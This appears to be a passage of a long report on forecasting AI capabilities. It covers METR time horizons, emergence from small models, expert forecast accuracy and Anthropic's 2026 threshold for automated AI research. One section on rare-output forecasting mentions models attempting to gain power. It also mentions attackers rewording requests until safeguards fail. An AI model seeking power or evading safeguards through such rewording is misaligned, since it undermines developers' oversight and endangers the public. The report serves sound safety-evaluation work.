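METR's tasks are most relevant to thresholds for automated AI research, since they consist largely of software and research engineering. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that METR also studied AI's effect on research directly and estimated that it was speeding up progress at Anthropic about twofold. The chart is of little use for biological weapons thresholds. METR found that time horizons in other fields grew at similar rates but differed greatly in length. On tasks that require using a computer by sight, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software, a gap of more than three years at the old doubling time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

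METR warns that even in software, a horizon of eight hours does not mean that a model can work alone for eight hours, or that a manager can hand it any shorter task. Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and the test has too few tasks to measure a rate that high. The people who set the times were also new to each task, so an eight-hour task is closer to a day's work for a new contractor than for someone who knows the code. Early 2025 models, with horizons of about an hour, slowed experienced open-source developers down. Later models seem to speed developers up, but METR can no longer measure the effect well because some developers refuse to do the comparison work without AI.

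The main dispute about the chart is now how large the gap is between tests and real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. Naam estimates METR-style horizons from the models' scores on a broad index of benchmarks. At 80% success, those estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

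A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 18 months at the November rate, which is larger than any of the statistical errors above. The comparison is imperfect because the long horizons are reconstructions, not METR measurements, and some of the tasks that employees give a model may be impossible for anyone. But the direction is plausible. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

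The likely reason is that developers train models heavily on problems whose answers a program can check, and METR's tasks have the same property. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautions that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

METR's November update tested this by adding tasks that require judgment. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. They did worse at designing new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

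If automating AI research depends on choosing good experiments as much as on running them, that threshold is further away than the chart suggests. But the lag may not be permanent. A year ago, METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, and it now rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". This shows that models are improving, but we can't calculate a doubling time from two verbal grades. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

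## Predicting abilities from smaller models and early signs

METR's time horizons describe existing models. Before paying for a much larger training run, a developer would like to know what the new model will be able to do, including things no current model can do. Small models are cheap to train, so researchers have looked in them for early signs of such abilities.

### Smooth loss and sudden passes

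Developers can forecast pretraining loss well. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns some probability to "chocolate". The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives each correct token, averaged over all the tokens in a text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 90% would have a loss of 0.105.

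Loss follows a scaling law: each tenfold increase in training compute shrinks the part of the loss that training can remove by about the same proportion. Scores on particular tasks are much less regular. Suppose a task has one correct answer, 100 tokens long, and the model has to write it exactly. Its chance of doing so is the product of the 100 probabilities, which equals exp(−100 × loss). If the loss on those tokens halves with every tenfold increase in compute, the results look like this:

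| Training compute | Loss per token | Chance of the exact answer | −ln(chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.00001% | 16 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.03% | 8 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 1.8% | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 14% | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 37% | 1 |

On 50 such tasks, the first two models would probably solve none and the third at most one. The fifth would solve 18 or 19. The ability seems to appear suddenly on a chart of pass rates, although the typical probability of each token rose only gradually, from 85% to 99%.

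The trend reappears in the last column, where the value halves in every row, so the first three models are enough to predict the fifth. The tester has to measure very small probabilities, either by sampling thousands of answers or by looking up the probability the model gives to a known correct answer. Converting the loss back to a pass rate also magnifies small errors. If the forecast loss for the third model is 10% too high or too low, the predicted pass rate is 1.2% or 2.7% instead of 1.8%.

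In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that new abilities seemed to appear suddenly because of all-or-nothing scoring. *Understanding AI from the Inside* accepts this explanation for some cases but not all, because sharp changes also appear in continuous scores and inside models. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) scored two multiple-choice tests by the probability assigned to the right answer and still found a sudden rise. A finer score helps only if weaker models are making some progress that it can measure.

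### Forecasting GPT-4's coding score

The best-known forecast of this kind is now history. While GPT-4 was still in training, OpenAI registered predictions of its results on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and published the outcome in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, using a formula much like the last column of the table:

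average of −log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Here C is training compute, and α and k are constants fitted to the small models. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were close for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

That is impressive accuracy over a thousandfold range, but OpenAI could fit the curve only to problems that every small model solved at least once in many tries. The method leaves out abilities that small models never show, the ones that worry a safety team most. A later attempt with a finer-grained score also produced a scaling law for individual tasks. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that this attempt covered models of up to 2.4 billion parameters, about a seventieth of GPT-3's size.

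The thousandfold range also gave OpenAI notice only from when it settled on a training method until the large run ended, which was probably months. Effective compute takes more than three years to grow a thousandfold at the ninefold yearly rate used earlier, but the small models in such a forecast have to share the large model's training method, so a developer can't make the forecast until it has settled on that method.

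Outsiders can't train a series of small models using a company's recipe. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) worked around this with observational scaling laws, built from about 100 public models. They reduced the models' benchmark scores to a few underlying abilities and assumed that each model family converts compute into those abilities at its own rate. They then fitted an S-shaped curve linking the abilities to success on harder tasks, which let them predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent from its scores on simpler tests. This saves a developer some expensive testing, but developers can't make a forecast from a model's own scores until the model exists.

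### Bringing an ability forward by fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues tackled the harder case, in which every available model still scores at chance. They found that fine-tuning a model on a task makes the ability appear at a weaker stage of pretraining, and that more examples bring it forward further. Their "emergence law" describes the shift:

E(D) = k × log(D)^α + C

E is the pretraining loss at which the ability appears after fine-tuning on D examples, and k, α and C are constants to fit. The researchers fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data and fitted the curve. They then extended it down to the few examples that fit in a prompt, to predict the loss at which a model will start to succeed without fine-tuning.

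The study used partly trained versions of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The four tests covered exam questions, school mathematics, common sense and grammar. The predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true loss on all four, and often much closer. In some cases the method worked using only models trained with a quarter of the compute at which the ability appears.

At a growth rate of ninefold a year, fourfold growth takes about 7.6 months, which is enough notice for a developer to start on safeguards before the next large run. But Snell and colleagues chose tasks that larger models could already do, so they knew the ability would appear. The method also needs training examples, and even the smallest useful sets typically contain a few hundred. Few people would want to write that many worked examples of making a weapon, and examples of hacking tasks that take an expert days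 would be expensive to produce.

### Rare outputs from a small sample

A company can test a model on only a small fraction of the questions users will send, so a dangerous answer may first appear after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) estimates how likely each test question is to produce the bad output, then uses the highest of these probabilities to project how the maximum grows with the number of questions.

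Suppose the worst of 10 questions produces a harmful answer once in a million tries, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10,000. The negative natural logarithm of the probability has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third for every hundredfold increase in the number of questions, the worst of a million questions will produce a harmful answer about once in 150 tries. A tester who asked each of the 1,000 questions once would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers.

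According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, such forecasts stayed accurate for up to a thousand times as many questions as the sample contained. The behaviours they covered included help with dangerous chemical synthesis and attempts to gain power. These are closer to developers' concerns than grammar tests are, but the forecasts are about wider use of the same model, so they don't predict how the next model will behave.

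It also assumes that future questions resemble the test questions. Jones and colleagues suggest building the sample from past usage or a small trial release, which is reasonable for ordinary users. An attacker who keeps rewording a request until it works breaks the assumption. Testers can search for such wordings themselves, but they may find unrealistic ones and miss some that people will use.

### Partial success on dangerous tasks

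A test that counts only complete attacks hides progress in the same way as the 100-token answer. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) proposed two finer scores.

In one method, based on milestones, testers divide a task into stages and start the model at each stage with the earlier ones already done. If it succeeds at four stages 80%, 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, its estimated chance of completing the whole task is the product, 1.4%. The stage results also show where the model gets stuck. A rise from 10% to 20% at the last stage doubles the estimate while complete successes are still rare.

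The other score is the amount of help a model needs. At a difficult step, the model proposes several actions and an expert picks the best. Choosing one of eight provides up to 3 bits of information. A model that needs this help four times has used up to 12 bits, and the chance of making the same choices by luck is about 1 in 4,000. If its successor needs help only twice, it uses up to 6 bits and the chance is 1 in 64. Bits are also the negative logarithm of a probability, so forecasters can hope for the same kind of steady decline as in the table.

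Højmark and colleagues (2024) compared both scores with how often agents actually completed the tasks. The milestone score was too low on many realistic tasks, partly because an agent may not follow the route the testers laid out. The help score was too low on every task, and by a larger margin. In a safety test, underestimating a model's ability is worse than overestimating it. A developer can still use either score to follow a trend if the bias stays about the same from one model to the next, but shouldn't treat the estimated chance of success as an upper limit.

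Partial scores can also reveal that AI helped people when the final result does not. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, people with access to AI did no better on the main measure but got further through the steps. That looks like a leading indicator, but no repeat of the trial has yet shown that later models help novices finish the work.

### Mechanisms that form before the ability shows

Some researchers look inside the model for even earlier signs. The clearest case is a small network learning addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. It soon gets its training examples right, but fails on new ones for a long time before abruptly succeeding. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how researchers worked out the finished network's method and measured how much of it was in place earlier in training. They found that the method had developed steadily while the test score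 stayed flat.

Language models provide some similar evidence. In one experiment, an internal structure that tracks syntax appeared before scores on a grammar test improved, and suppressing the structure delayed the improvement, which is good evidence that the two are connected. In another, the parts of the model that recall facts formed while performance had plateaued. But some mechanisms do not form ahead of the ability they support. Induction heads, which let a model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the text, form during the same short stretch of training in which that ability improves.

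In almost all of this work, researchers study the finished mechanism, then search for traces of it in copies of the model saved earlier in training. To get a warning about an ability that no model has yet, they would need to know what its mechanism looks like without an example to study. The lead time is also short, because the early signs found so far come from the same training run as the ability they precede.

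### The 2026 break in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 and proposed loss as a shared measure for safety standards (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 of these models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls as far in nine months as it would have in a little over five years at the old one. The ratio could be anywhere from four to ten depending on the fit, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

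The effect on a pass-or-fail score could be large. If the loss on a 20-token line of code fell at these rates, the chance of writing exactly that line would grow 1.6-fold a year at the old rate and 23-fold at the new one, until it approached 100%. An error of 0.1 in predicting where an ability appears, the outer limit for Snell and colleagues, would have been worth four and a half years of OpenAI's earlier progress and is worth eight months now. (The two groups measured loss on different texts, so this is only a rough comparison.)

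The break is consistent with the scaling laws, which relate loss to compute for a given training method, not to dates. Raschka would like to see the same chart with compute on the horizontal axis. Without it, outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from larger runs and how much from better methods. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests the break came from OpenAI failing to scale up pretraining for two years, after which the delayed improvements arrived together in a model from about March 2026. If so, the pace should slow once the backlog is used up.

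The faster fall in OpenAI's loss may also be partly a measurement problem. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that a change in how the models split text into tokens may have distorted the results, and that OpenAI admitted the test text was small, but doubts that measurement problems explain the curve. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, which makes a purely measurement-based explanation less likely.

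A bigger difficulty for forecasting abilities is that loss and ability have moved at different times. OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while METR's time horizons went from minutes to hours. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in its ability measures to the arrival of reasoning models, well before loss began falling faster in 2026. However, an index based on WeirdML V2, where models get five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Techkoll reports that two broad indices of ability showed no matching change when the fall in loss sped up. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, which loss does not capture.

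Much of the ability that forecasts based on loss miss comes from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but is not affected by reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A forecast based on loss alone would have missed this 22-point difference, which is about 16 months of progress at the 16.6 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the best models.

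Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the problem across 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Loss and release date together accounted for 90% of the variation in the models' scores on Epoch AI's index. But among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models improved. The uncertainty range for that ratio is 35% to 75%. Ivanov isn't sure the figure applies to closed models, but if it does, loss misses about half the movement toward a threshold.

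### From benchmarks to a developer's threshold

None of the forecasting studies above predicted when a model would reach a threshold in a developer's safety policy. Each would need something more before a developer could use it that way:

| Method | Reach so far | What a real threshold would also require |
|---|---|---|
| Small runs with the same training method | 1,000 times the compute, on short coding problems | Dangerous tasks on which small models sometimes succeed |
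| Fine-tuning weak models | Up to 4 times the compute, on four standard tests | Hundreds of examples of the dangerous task |
| Extrapolating rare outputs | 1,000 times as many questions, for the same model | Test questions like those a determined attacker would ask |
| Milestones and amount of help | Estimates for the model under test | Stages that an attacker could not skip, and scores for several successive models |
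| Internal mechanisms | Part of one training run, in small or simple cases | Knowledge of a mechanism that no model yet has |

Forecasting from smaller models is most promising for cyberattacks. A program can check each stage of a simulated attack, and small models already complete some of the early stages. A developer could register a forecast before a large training run and score it a few months later. Forecasting is much harder in biology, because even a perfect forecast of a model's test scores would not show how much the model helps a novice.

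## Forecasts by experts and forecasting panels

When no small model shows an ability and there is no trend to extend, a developer can still ask people when they expect a model to have it. Enough AI forecasts made since 2021 have now resolved to show how well this works. Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast test scores would improve, and they overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory.

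### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest invited people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Nearly three quarters of the respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something like human extinction. A group with these views seems more likely than most to forecast too much progress.

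| Question | At the time | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
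| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

Among the benchmarks, forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, the one closest to a developer's safety threshold. The odds of success rose more than eightfold in a year, while the median respondent had expected them to triple, about half as many doublings. Epoch AI read the few dozen written explanations and suggests two causes. Some respondents reasoned from how hard the exercises looked instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny, so their forecasts reflected what they expected companies to publish more than what they expected models to be able to do.

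The near-perfect median forecast on FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the actual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterward.

The ranges were more reliable than the medians. For each question, between 111 and 149 people gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome, and on average 77% of those ranges did. Revenue was the clear exception, partly because of an outdated starting figure and partly because revenue grew almost fivefold in the year, while many respondents assumed it would double or triple.

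AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise in model autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. It dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so the forecast for that category could not be scored. If the three rises were independent, the medians would imply a 12% chance of all three happening, so the outcome is only mild evidence that respondents were too sceptical.

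OpenAI moved to High as a precaution, so a respondent who doubted that models would help non-experts much may have been right about that and still misjudged what OpenAI would do. Epoch AI therefore goes too far in counting the 30% as a failure to foresee how much models would help non-experts.

### Todd's scoring of 18 months

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared a wider set of forecasts with events up to October 2026. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

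Many of his figures come from a standing panel described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The panel surveys 339 experts every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts thought the score would reach 90% by then. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026. The best models scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

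Revenue also grew faster than forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue at the end of 2026, but they had $100 billion by July. The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median date for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. The median expert on the panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040, and Todd put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

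Todd is not a neutral scorer, because he picked the forecasts himself and had argued in a March 2025 article that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility. But he is candid about his own errors. Of his five formal forecasts on the panel, three were within his stated range and two were much too low. Several of the misses also share a cause. If models improve faster than expected at reasoning, forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue can all be wrong for the same reason, so counting them separately exaggerates the evidence.

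Anyone who scores open forecasts early will find more underestimates than overestimates, because a forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low in July but cannot prove too high until the year is over. For example, Todd's own median of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high, but in October he could not yet count it as a miss. The AI Digest questions avoid this bias because they all closed on the same date, and the errors there were more mixed.

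Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario. In July they raised that estimate to about 75%, a pace at which a year of the scenario takes 16 months. But their revenue forecast was too low. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd notes that the scenario described the course of events its authors thought most likely, which was earlier than their median forecast.

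### Earlier contests

The tendency to run late predates the recent acceleration. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to four AI results that later came about:

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
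|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, experts expected 0.60 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. So their low AI forecasts don't reflect a general habit of doubting new technology.

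Individual forecasters in the tournament and the median of the whole group also failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned things that change slowly, which favours such a rule. Still, a developer who already has a good trend for a test has little reason to replace it with a panel. Panels are more useful for questions that have no trend to extend, such as how a company or an attacker will behave.

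### A virology score that models had already reached

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, is the closest anyone has come to testing a forecast of a dangerous AI ability. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters predicted when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment and what to do next.

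In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a virology test only after 2030. The researchers then had virologists sit the test and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top team in April 2025, more than five years earlier than forecast. The respondents considered this ability dangerous. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched the top team.

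The respondents underestimated how good the models already were. Misjudging the speed of progress can't account for much of this error, because there was almost no distance left to cover. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. A model released in February 2024 had already beaten the median virologist, and one from October 2024 had outscored three quarters of them. A few days of testing would have improved the forecast more than further thought about trends. OpenAI, which could test its own unreleased models, was warning by February 2025 that they were close to its biology threshold.

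The test has no practical component, however, and forecasters made the opposite error about laboratory work, overestimating how many people would succeed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters what share of participants in the trial with 153 novices would complete the three core tasks, before the results came out. Their median of 27% for people with AI was about five times the actual rate. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% without AI and 16% with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, although their figures imply the smallest relative benefit from AI. The groups were small, with only 17 virologists, so the ranking is less certain than the overall overestimate.

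Biology forecasters expected AI to reach the test score years later than it did, but they overestimated how much it would help beginners with lab work. A developer's threshold depends on that help, so the virology case alone does not show that the real danger also arrived five years ahead of the forecasts.

The estimates of risk are harder to interpret. The 77 forecasters gave a median of 0.3% for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, even though o3 had by then reached the score that earlier experts had said would raise the risk to 1.5%. The forecasters were a different group and used a slightly broader definition of an outbreak. But if the experts' estimate had reliably predicted what people would believe once a model passed the test, the later figure should have been higher. A company that planned to tighten its safeguards when expert estimates of risk went up might have waited indefinitely.

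### Planning around late forecasts

Suppose safeguards take nine months to build, and a panel forecasts that models will reach a capability threshold in 24 months. The developer therefore plans to start work in month 15. If models reach the threshold in month 12, the work will not have begun, and on that schedule the safeguards will be finished a year late.

Halving every forecast corrects the error only while the pace of progress stays the same. With the halved forecast, the developer expects the crossing in month 12, starts work on the safeguards in month 3 and, if the pace holds, finishes just in time. If progress doubles in speed again, models reach the threshold in month 6 and the safeguards are six months late. If progress slows to the rate the panel first assumed, the safeguards are ready a year early.

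Forecasters learn, though unevenly. In a contest on AI benchmarks that Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Todd attributes his early errors to placing his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and to overlooking that a rise from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both habits.

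Forecasters can also overcorrect, as they did on FrontierMath after o3. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, forecast METR's time horizons in January 2026 and replaced that forecast with a much higher one in March, but the January forecast has so far been more accurate.

Other panels seem not to have corrected enough. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the standing panel's round from April and May 2026. The median expert expected the time horizon at 80% success to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling about every seven months, METR's long-run rate from March 2025, which had already proved too slow. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a model at 3 hours 6 minutes. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*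 describes the previous winter's round, in which the median expert expected a score of 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. A model reached that score soon after the survey closed, though the set was so small that this took only a few extra solutions.

A developer can act on the probability of a crossing instead of the median forecast. By the earlier formula, a company that considers a missed crossing 19 times as bad as a false alarm should act at a probability of 5%. The experts in the 2022 tournament gave all four AI results a higher probability than that, and superforecasters did so for three of them. Even forecasts that looked far too pessimistic about AI progress would therefore have justified precautions in time. Acting at 5% also produces more false alarms, since most events with a 5% chance never happen.

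This also means asking panellists for both their early and central dates, and keeping their disagreement in the results. Murphy and colleagues found that 51% of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts, and 49% from each expert's own uncertainty. A developer who sees only the median expert's date misses both sources of variation. Even a wide spread of dates would not have corrected the virology forecast if every panellist had the same mistaken idea of what models could already do, so a panel should see current test results before it answers.

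## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research in 2026

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends mainly on how fast its models are improving, which takes months to measure, whereas most capability thresholds depend on what a model can do. In February 2026 the company argued that the risk from its models automating research was very low. By early November it was warning investors that it might soon reach the threshold. Several well-informed forecasters had expected much less acceleration.

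### What counts as double

Anthropic's July 2026 policy (version 3.4) gives two ways to cross the threshold. The first is for the models to become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is for AI progress to accelerate dramatically, for reasons probably related to automated research. The dispute in 2026 was about this second condition.

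Anthropic counts an acceleration as dramatic if it observes or expects its models' overall abilities to improve at double the usual rate. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

In the policy's example of a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two years of that growth into one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). At that pace, the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's 2023 policy would last 4.9 months instead of 9.8.

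Because the threshold uses the word "expect", Anthropic can cross it before the rate of progress has doubled, by forecasting that it will. This is useful because a doubled rate takes a long time to confirm. But the policy doesn't specify how soon the doubling has to come or how confident the company has to be, so two people with the same data can disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

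Crossing the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop development. The company plans to carry out ambitious security projects, keep complete logs of its AI development and have AI systems search them for threats, and write risk reports that outsiders review. Its promises to delay development, which depend on what competitors are doing, also apply to models at this level.

### How the definition changed during the year

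Anthropic has had a threshold for AI research since October 2024. Under version 3.1 of its policy (April 2026), the company compared the rate of progress only with the rate it would expect if AI contributed little to the research. In July it added a second comparison, with the fastest rate it had sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. To meet the threshold, progress must now be double both rates.

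Suppose good ideas are running out, so that progress without AI would have fallen to half its old rate, but AI tools keep it at the old rate. Progress is then twice what it would have been without AI, so the threshold could be met under the April wording, but it isn't met under the July wording because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic explained that the trend might well then continue without speeding up, and that the threshold is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI. It admitted that this had been hard to define.

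The change fits that purpose, and a past rate is easier to measure than a hypothetical one. The new wording also makes the threshold harder to reach, because a company could hand most of its research to AI and stay below the threshold as long as overall progress kept to its old pace. It took effect on 8 July, a week before the date as of which Anthropic assessed its models for its next risk report.

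### The estimates from February to November

Anthropic's February risk report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in May, with access to some unpublished material, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, though the review did not show that the conclusion was wrong. Anthropic based its case partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated.

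The next report came out on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's products. The published report acknowledged that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research considerably, but put the gain at less than double.

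The private version was less definite. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from one of the private report's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as normal, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR was right, because when an estimate is this close to a threshold, its closeness is the most important fact to report, and a yes-or-no answer leaves it out.

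Mowshowitz cites further figures from two of Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. They are a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, from the September card for Claude Opus 5.5, and one of about 1.7 times, from a card for a Haiku model.

In the first week of November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the US public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no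 payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

| Estimate | Pace of progress, where 1 is normal |
|---|---|
| August risk report, public version | Below 2 |
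| August risk report, private version | Just below 2, possibly above |
| METR's calculation from an indicator in the private version | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| Haiku system card | About 1.7 |
| METR's study, main measurement | 1.9 |
| The same, under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same, with all developers' models included | 1.4 |

The rise from 1.5 to 1.7 to 1.9 over a few weeks mostly does not reflect steady acceleration. Mowshowitz attributes the increase from 1.7 to 1.9 to the inclusion of more internal models. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

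### Whether Anthropic had already crossed

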